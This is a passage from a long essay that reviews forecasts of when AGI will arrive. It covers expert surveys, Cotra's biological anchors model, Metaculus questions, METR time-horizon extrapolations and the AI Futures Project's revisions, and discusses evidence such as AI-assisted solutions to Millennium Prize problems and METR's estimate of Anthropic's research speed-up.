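Experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030, then estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match. The average estimate for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

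Suppose one expert is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and otherwise expects no one to. Both could answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance. The second could also reasonably answer 0%, because that is the single most likely share. The average answer doesn't show which of these views people held.

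The institute accepted the criticism, apparently persuaded in large part by a critic who writes as titotal. *Introducing LEAP* now says the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. The correction matters for anyone who quotes the early LEAP results as odds.

The 2026 AGI question doesn't have the same flaw. Respondents gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree, so the 80% is a probability, though of a vote rather than of AGI.

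LEAP's clearest evidence of changing opinion comes from a question about AI's impact, which the institute asked in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. The question used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panellists gave the chance that AI would reach each level by 2040. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of these respondents moved by no more than a point. Because the same people answered the same question nine months apart, the increase is good evidence of a real but small revision.

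In the second round, the experts gave an average 35% chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture by 2040. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. Comparing averages with medians is imprecise, but many of the experts evidently think AI could transform society before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI.

### AI safety leaders and laboratory staff

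People who work on AI safety give much earlier dates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees when AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. Fifty-nine attendees let them publish their answers. The median was 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The latest was 2045, two years before the ESPAI average of 2047.

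The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. They used ESPAI's standard for automating a job, but leaving out the hardest tenth of jobs should make the date earlier, perhaps much earlier. So 2033 and ESPAI's 2116 are forecasts of different events.

LEAP is a closer comparison, because its experts answered only two or three months later. Their target was also easier in one important respect, since the summit's definition included physical jobs and theirs didn't. Several people at the summit said physical work had pushed their dates later, one of them by one to three years. Yet the summit's median was 17 years earlier than LEAP's conditional estimate of 2050, and about 24 years earlier than its unconditional estimate. The differences in definition don't easily explain a gap that large, so most of it probably comes from differences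 between the two groups of people.

Selection is an obvious explanation. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away is less likely to make a career of preventing disasters from it or to be invited to the summit. The answers therefore can't represent AI researchers in general. They could still be right, because people who have spent years thinking about AGI may know more about it. By contrast, few ESPAI respondents said they had thought a great deal about the date.

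Employees of AI companies may be another group that expects advanced AI early. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, compared the company's staff with American adults. In the study, 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

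Neither question is about AGI, and a machine could make one great discovery while failing at many ordinary jobs. Anthropic employees' forecasts about their own work are more informative, because a company that could give most of its research and engineering to AI would be close to some of the milestones that forecasters use. The employees can see models before the public does, but they also chose to join a company that expects rapid progress, and many would benefit from it.

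## Forecasts from models and from professional forecasters

Most researchers who answer surveys haven't thought hard about when AGI will arrive. Forecasters have tried to do better by calculating when enough computing power will be affordable, by pooling the views of people who forecast regularly, and by extrapolating a measure of AI's current abilities. Their dates have mostly moved earlier since 2020, with an interruption in 2025. Ajeya Cotra's computing-power model gave a median of about 2050, which Cotra revised to 2040 two years later. Forecasters on the website Metaculus now expect general AI in April 2030. The AI Futures Project, which relies on extrapolation, moved its dates later in 2025 and then much earlier in 2026.

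### Biological anchors

Cotra built the model in 2020 at Open Philanthropy to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People call the model "biological anchors" because it uses the human brain as a guide to how much computation such an AI would need.

Earlier forecasters estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and when computers would match that speed. The AI Futures Project recounts that Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each arrived at a date in the late 2020s. But a program on a computer as fast as a brain would still have to be trained, so Cotra estimated the computation needed for training as well as for running the program.

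The model has four main inputs: the computation that training would take with the methods of 2020, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that amount, the price of computation, and the most that anyone would spend on it. Transformative AI becomes affordable when

spending × computation per dollar × gain from better algorithms ≥ computation needed with 2020 methods

The three terms on the left multiply, so small differences in their growth rates compound quickly. If they grow each year by factors of *s*, *c* and *a*, and the computation needed is *G* times what people can afford today, the wait is ln *G* / ln(*s* × *c* × *a*) years.

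In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) wrote that the model's median of about 2050 had been close to her own overall view in 2020, though her probabilities had "bounced around quite a lot". By 2022, her median for transformative AI had moved to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave a 15% chance by 2030. She still gave a 40% chance that it would arrive after 2050 or never.

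Cotra changed her forecast partly because AI had progressed surprisingly fast. She had also adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, and had come to think that "short-horizon" training might be enough to produce it. This means training on tasks where the program gets quick feedback, which takes much less computation than training on tasks that last for days. Possible regulation and the huge investments required were reasons to expect a longer wait.

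The model's worst mistake was about algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra with roughly predicting both the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation. But the model assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Cotra had warned at the time that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input.

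An invented example shows how much the rate of algorithmic progress matters. Suppose people in 2020 could afford a billionth of the computation they needed, and that rising spending and falling prices together doubled the affordable amount every year. The wait would be about 22 years if algorithms improved by 30% a year, but less than 12 if they improved by 200% a year. Tom Davidson later built a model that used the same kind of estimate and included the effect of AI speeding up its own development. It originally gave 2040, but the AI Futures Project reports that with updated inputs its median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

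The estimate of how much computation an AI needs is harder to correct, because nobody can check it until the AI exists. Cotra's more recent forecasts use a different kind of evidence. She now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and at the start of 2026 she forecast how its measure of software ability would change during the year. At the time, the best model succeeded about half the time on tasks that took a person around five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which she wrote about a month later, gives her median guess for the end of the year as 24 hours and says her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

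### Metaculus

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus and revise it later. Barnett (2020) wrote the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which opened in August 2020 and has drawn forecasts from about 1,900 people.

The question has strict rules so that people can agree on whether the event has happened. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market on the same question, uses the same rules. A single system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine and can send it pictures and sound as well as text. It must also answer exam questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and control a robot that assembles a model car from instructions.

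This target differs from AGI. Requiring the AI to assemble the car makes the date later, since an AI could do every office job and still fail that test. But an AI could also pass all these tests and still be unable to do many jobs, which makes the date earlier.

According to the Longterm Wiki, which keeps a March 2026 copy of the question page, the community's forecasts have historically moved earlier as AI has advanced. The more recent medians, however, have moved much later.

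| When | Median forecast | Approximate wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | 5 years |
| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 years |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | 7½ years |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6½ years |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | 3½ years |

The median moved three and a half years later during 2025 and has since returned to the same month as in early 2025, which is now about a year and a half closer. Individual forecasters disagree much more than one would guess from the medians. In late October 2025, the middle half of the distribution ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

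Metaculus also has an easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which does not involve a robot. Its median forecast was December 2026 in late 2024 and August 2027 by October 2025. The date moved eight months later in a little under a year, but the expected wait hardly changed, so most of the shift reflects the passage of time.

Forecasting skill doesn't seem to produce agreement on when AGI will arrive. LEAP's superforecasters, who have measured records of accuracy, gave a conditional median of 2047, about 15 years later than Metaculus' March 2026 median. LEAP's demanding definition of AGI explains some of the gap. Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer, so people who find AGI interesting or think it is close may be overrepresented.

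### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then runs an AI on the same tasks. It fits an S-shaped curve that shows how the AI's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The AI's time horizon at 80% is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve crosses 80%. The AI itself may finish such a task in minutes.

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

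horizon = starting horizon × 2^(elapsed time ÷ doubling time)

To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to choose the horizon at which AI could do some important job, such as all the coding at an AI company. The wait is then the doubling time multiplied by log₂(required horizon ÷ starting horizon).

Suppose the horizon at 80% success is 3.1 hours in spring 2026, and replacing a company's coders requires a horizon of one work-year (2,000 hours). The horizon then has to grow by a factor of 645, or about 9.3 doublings. If it doubles every four months, it will reach a work-year in 37 months, in spring 2029. If it doubles every 5.5 months, that will take 51 months, until summer 2030.

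| Required horizon | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 23 months | 32 months | 40 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 37 months | 51 months | 65 months |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | 44 months | 60 months | 76 months |
| 100 work-years (200,000 hours) | 16.0 | 64 months | 88 months | 112 months |

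Tripling the required horizon adds only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the fastest rate in the table. If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time. A forecaster can therefore be quite wrong about either horizon without changing the date much. An error in the doubling time matters more because it affects every doubling.

METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the long-run doubling time at about the same, 210 days, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), but estimated 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. His extrapolation, also published on Redwood's blog, assumed a doubling time of 170 days and projected that AI would manage month-long tasks at 80% reliability in four years, or about 2029. Starting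 from a task length of 3.1 hours and doubling every four months gives the spring of 2028.

In early 2026 METR revised its measurements, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones. The new data supported the faster trend. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that the pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had begun putting much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding successful attempts, but they can't keep multiplying its share of their spending once that share is already large. The argument is reasonable, though the horizon was still growing quickly in April 2026.

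### What the full model adds

The AI Futures Project starts from the same trend, but in its model the horizon grows with "effective compute" rather than with time. Effective compute combines the computing power used for training with improvements in software, and the predicted date depends on how quickly companies can increase it.

This model allows for two changes that the simple formula ignores. Growth in computing power may slow as companies run short of chips, energy or investment, and AI can speed up its own progress by helping with AI research. The model runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, which produces a probability for each year instead of a single date.

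In the model, each doubling of the horizon can also be easier than the one before. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. A steady exponential trend never reaches infinity, so the AI Futures Project argues that the trend must eventually become faster than exponential.

The effect on dates is large. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, *n* doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months. The 9.3 doublings to a work-year then take 25 months, instead of 37 at a constant four months each, and infinitely many doublings take only 40 months. In the project's December 2025 forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo found that switching from this kind of growth to a plain exponential delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

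After the automated coder, the model tracks "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives when AI matches the best human researcher at this too. Progress then explodes only if each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last. Ten doublings take 3.2 times as long as the first if each takes 70% as long as the one before, but 26 times as long if each takes 20% longer. With Eli Lifland's inputs in December 2025, the middle case was the slower of these, though doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. These figures count only improvements in research taste, and extra computing power would speed up progress.

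The modelers also adjust the results by hand. Lifland's version of the model put the arrival of the automated coder in late 2030, but he moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for a possible shortage of training data and for unnoticed mistakes.

### Objections to the measure

The hardest problem is deciding what horizon is long enough. Kokotajlo wondered in December 2025 whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether it would need to be 100 years. In the table above, the dates for those two horizons are more than three years apart even with the fastest doubling time. A work-year of coding also differs from a person's year in a job, which involves remembering colleagues, changing priorities and noticing when an assignment is a mistake.

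An AI's time horizon depends heavily on the type of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. An AI can keep trying at such a task until the tests pass. Cotra's median forecast for the same date was a horizon of one day on METR's mixture of tasks. Both forecasts could be right because they cover different kinds of tasks.

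METR's measurements also have technical problems. The people who set the times for its longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who set them for the shorter ones. The curve can also give an AI a shorter measured horizon after it improves on some tasks. Kokotajlo guessed that neither problem made much difference.

Cost may matter more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones as AI improved. Paying experts to spend weeks on each task is expensive, and Kokotajlo worried that METR might give up measuring horizons by 2027. Forecasters would then lose the data when they most needed to know whether the trend was bending upwards.

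Despite all this, in April 2026 the project still considered the horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. Its advantage over biological anchors is that forecasters can see within months whether the trend is holding.

### "AI 2027" and the retreat from it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Many readers took the title as a prediction that this would happen in 2027.

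The year 2027 was the authors' most likely single year, but not their median. If someone thinks AGI will probably come soon but might take decades, their most likely year comes before the year when the odds reach 50%. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and that other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. It suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

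The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts, made over several years, for when AGI will arrive. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates below apply the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that month.

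| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's largest change came before the table starts. The project infers a median of about 2050 from a forecast he made in early 2020, and by November of that year he gave even odds that a "point of no return" would come by 2030. Lifland took longer to reach similar dates, partly because he assumed that people who work on AI were biased towards short timelines.

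Both moved later during 2025. The new model, published in December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, and the authors attributed more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence about AI. For the five-year version of the gap, they gave this breakdown:

| Change to the model | Delay |
| --- | --- |
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
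| Revised inputs, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |

In the old model, each software improvement was no harder to find than the one before. The model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI was speeding up research. Correcting these errors in the original forecast provides little evidence about whether AI had slowed down.

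Several newspapers exaggerated the change by reporting it as a delay from 2027. They compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one, and some attributed the model's default output to Kokotajlo although it used Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's median AGI date moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

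### Shorter again in 2026

In April 2026 the project moved its median dates for the automated coder earlier, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was the faster doubling time. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

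This adjustment shows how much judgement goes into the model. A new AI with a longer horizon is evidence that the trend is continuing. Using the same AI as a reason to lower the target moves the date earlier a second time. That can be reasonable if the AI turns out to be more useful than its horizon suggested, but the trend itself can't show whether it is.

By August the authors wanted a better target. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced two more ways to date the automated coder. One relates AI companies' revenue to the ability of their models. The authors preferred the other, which uses coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

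wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time at five months. Reaching the required uplift takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the full model's middle estimate, adds less than four months.

The weakness of this method is that forecasters don't agree on the current uplift. Staff at Anthropic reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, figures that METR thought were too low. Keeping Kokotajlo's other numbers, a starting value of 4 gives a wait of 13 months and a starting value of 1.2 gives 33 months. The time horizon is a good measurement of where AI is now, but it gives forecasters a vaguer target than uplift does.

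All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for the automated coder, which made him more confident. A check against the "AI 2027" scenario added to his confidence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that reality was moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. But Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs for all three methods himself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have subconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

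The August update also clarified that the dates assume development goes as fast as technically possible, without government limits or a deliberate slowdown. The authors hadn't been consistent about this before, so comparisons with their earlier forecasts are a little uncertain.

### November 2026

In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest on the team, gave SAR even odds of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Even the most aggressive August version of the model had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4%.

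Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations and also reran their model, keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate.

| Method | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Full model, keeping only matching simulations | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in speed-up for each gain in general ability | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can automate | Late 2027 |
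| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but they aren't independent. Several of the methods use Anthropic's own data, so their dates will be too early if the company is unusual or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them. The February date is the least convincing. It comes from a small minority of simulations that the authors had considered unlikely in August. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, before working out why the model had been wrong.

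Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier that month. Sentinel, a group that forecasts large-scale risks, changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the project's update but put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There’s No Time*). He thought that some people were now overreacting, and that others should have changed their minds months earlier because of what the companies were already saying.

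In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objected to the next step, from SAR to an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. He had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier article, but pointed out that they concern only AI research. An AI might become the world's best AI researcher and still lack the data to master other fields, where results can take longer to collect and are harder to judge. He also thought that extra computing power for experiments might account for much of Anthropic's progress.

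His point about other fields is a good one. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research should make everyone expect SAR sooner. It should make people expect superintelligence sooner only to the extent that they already thought SAR would quickly lead to superintelligence, and they can't tell from the November data whether it will.

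## The evidence that moved expert opinion

The AI Futures Project said it moved its forecast to 2027 mainly because of one METR report. Most shifts in expert opinion are harder to explain because ESPAI reports experts' dates without their reasons. The main way to look for a cause is to compare when the evidence appeared with when the forecasts changed.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that language models improve with size in a very regular way. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts the next word. Kaplan's team trained models of many sizes and found that, as long as nothing else held a model back,

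loss = *k* × (computing power)^(−0.05)

where *k* is a constant. This is a power law, so multiplying the computing power by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same proportion. Ten times the computing power leaves 89% of the loss, a thousand times leaves 71%, and a million times leaves half.

GPT-3 came out a few months later. It had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and its loss stayed close to the trend. It could also do tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for, such as simple arithmetic, when given a few examples in the prompt.

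Sceptics had argued that AGI depended on new ideas, and that nobody could predict when those would come. If bigger models were reliably better, the timing depended partly on money and chips, which people can forecast. But the scaling law predicts a model's loss rather than its abilities, and nobody knew how low the loss had to go before a model could do a scientist's job. Even a millionfold increase in computing power only halves the loss, so someone could accept the law completely and still expect a very long wait.

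A few forecasters, including Kokotajlo and Cotra, had moved their dates much earlier by 2022, but most researchers don't seem to have reacted much. The 2019 survey and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) both reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by about 2060. The 2022 survey ran between June and August, two years after GPT-3. Its method had hardly changed since 2016, so it is unlikely to have missed a large shift in opinion. The comparison with 2019 is looser because that survey used a reworded definition of HLMI.

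The scaling laws may still have had a delayed effect. A researcher who knew about them in 2022 had reason to expect the next models to be better, and would have taken a surprising new model more seriously.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Both releases came between the 2022 and 2023 editions of ESPAI, a period AI Impacts called "eventful." Between those editions, the forecast date for HLMI moved about 13 years earlier, and the forecast date for full automation moved 48 years earlier.

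ChatGPT is a slightly odd explanation for this, because it ran on a model that OpenAI had finished training in early 2022, and GPT-3 was already more than two years old. Researchers who followed language models closely learned little from it about what the technology could do. But most ESPAI respondents probably worked on something else, and a free chatbot let them see that one program could write code, explain a joke and draft a letter. GPT-4 was better evidence about the future. Only a few months later, it did much better than ChatGPT's original model on a wide range of exams, roughly as someone who trusted the scaling trend would have predicted.

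A 13-year shift sounds like a huge reaction to two products, but it doesn't take very strong evidence. Suppose a researcher in 2022 gave HLMI a constant yearly chance and a median of 37 years, the survey's figure. That researcher saw a 37% chance of HLMI by 2047, which is odds of about 0.6 to 1. To reach even odds by 2047, as in the 2023 survey, the researcher needs

new odds = old odds × strength of evidence

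1 = 0.6 × 1.7

The evidence therefore has to be only 1.7 times as likely if HLMI arrives by 2047 as if it doesn't. GPT-4 could easily have been that informative. The date moves so far because the probability of HLMI rises slowly from year to year.

Nearly all the evidence that these systems caused the shift is its timing. If researchers had changed their minds because of what they saw AI do, their forecasts for particular tasks should also have moved a lot, but those moved only about a year earlier on average. Many tasks were already forecast to be close, which limits how far they could move. Even so, respondents seem to have become more willing to believe in early dates generally, rather than working out from ChatGPT how long each ability would take.

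### Reasoning models and agents

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used "reasoning model", meaning one that writes out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and it did better when it had more time to work on a question. Companies now had a second way to use computing power to improve their models, at a time when many people suspected that training ever larger models on more text was bringing smaller gains.

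AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and kept 421 respondents after filtering. One question concerned FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original mathematics problems that typically take an expert hours or days. On 20 December, OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3. By the end of 2024, o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath, which was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts.

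This comparison is the clearest sign that reasoning models changed what people expected, because the two groups answered the same question only weeks apart. The groups may have differed in other ways, since people chose when to reply. The question was also about a test score a year ahead, and someone could raise that forecast without changing their date for AGI.

Faster progress did not consistently lead to earlier AGI forecasts. During 2025, the Metaculus median date for general AI moved three and a half years further into the future. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates later, though mostly because it had corrected its model. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would last or return to the older trend, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the two.

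By spring 2026, there was clearer evidence that AI progress had accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that steepens, to four measures of AI ability. It then tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. This is fairer than comparing how well they match the old data, since a steepening curve will usually match it better simply because it can bend. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

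Companies had also turned reasoning models into agents, which carry out long series of actions such as editing a program and running its tests until it works. In a survey from May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without the tools, depending on the question. Respondents put the figure at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. Their median estimate for speed was higher, at 3 times, because people can finish work faster without all of it being worth doing. METR had tentative reasons to think the answers were too high, and respondents were judging 2025 from memory. Still, they reported a large change in a single year, the same year in which several forecasters who had moved their timelines later began moving them earlier again.

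### Mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by 2024 mathematicians had solved one. Todd reports that in the December 2024 edition of ESPAI, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind.

Other forecasters expected it sooner. In 2025 LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while the most sceptical quarter gave 10% or less. Metaculus (2024) posed a stricter question, which requires an AI to settle such a problem independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

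| Who | What AI had to do | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESPAI respondents, December 2024 | Solve a problem of Millennium Prize class | Median about 2054 |
| 17 Metaculus forecasters | Solve one independently, with journal publication | Median December 2035 |
| LEAP's experts, 2025 | Solve one or substantially help | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | Solve one or substantially help | 7% by December 2027 |

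If LEAP's probabilities rise in a straight line between 2030 and 2040, they reach 50% in 2037 or 2038. That is about 16 years before the ESPAI date, partly because helping a mathematician solve the problem is much easier for AI than solving it alone. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 225 people gave a 40% chance that AI, rather than people, would solve the next Millennium problem, whenever that happened.

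On 8 September 2026, 21 months after the ESPAI survey, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth flow can "blow up" and reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. The official problem statement accepts this as a solution. According to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

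The same article describes a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute matters for the Metaculus question, which requires the AI to have worked independently, but not for LEAP's, which requires only substantial help from the AI.

In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed and is another of the seven problems. Todd writes that by October AI had already solved hundreds of other important open problems.

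A researcher whose median forecast for AI solving a Millennium problem was 2054, and who assumed the same chance every year, would have given it only a 4% chance of happening within 21 months. Todd was more optimistic about AI than most, but still gave it only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 prediction as "pure fantasy".

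The rapid rise in FrontierMath scores had been some warning. In August 2025 Todd predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd thinks he misread low scores. On this kind of test, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be only a few doublings from a high one. He had also expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

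That gap is why mathematics bears on AGI timelines. Many sceptics thought machines lacked insight, and Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of work that requires insight. After November 2026, it is hard to argue that AI can't have new ideas, or that the ideas AGI still needs must come from people working at human speed.

It would be a mistake to move a date for AGI 28 years earlier just because researchers' date for one kind of mathematics was 28 years too late. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and learn at once which ones work. It can't get such quick feedback on running a hospital or raising a child. Researchers also seem to have been wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. The 2023 ESPAI survey gave 2047 as the date for HLMI, seven years before the next survey's date for a Millennium problem, so the typical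 researcher expected machines to equal people at everything before they solved one. Since the problem was solved first, either AGI is much closer than researchers thought or great mathematics is easier for a machine than they thought. The second must be at least partly true, because AI still can't do many ordinary jobs.

No expert survey yet shows how much the proofs changed minds. The most recent AGI forecasts from ESPAI and LEAP predate September 2026. The evidence so far comes from individuals, such as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who explained his change of mind in a November 2026 essay, "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development".

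### METR's estimate of the speed-up

Forecasters had said in advance that evidence of AI speeding up AI research would matter. For a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to estimate the chance that progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues called this kind of speed-up the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, and suggested that planners drop assumptions about long timelines if AI came to automate more than half of AI research.

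For most of 2026 the evidence was unclear. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell. Anthropic's Mythos model looked like a jump, especially on agentic tasks, but it was only one data point, and the jump might have come from an increase in training compute that the company couldn't sustain. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

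The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff then worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

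The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it had risen since.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
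| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

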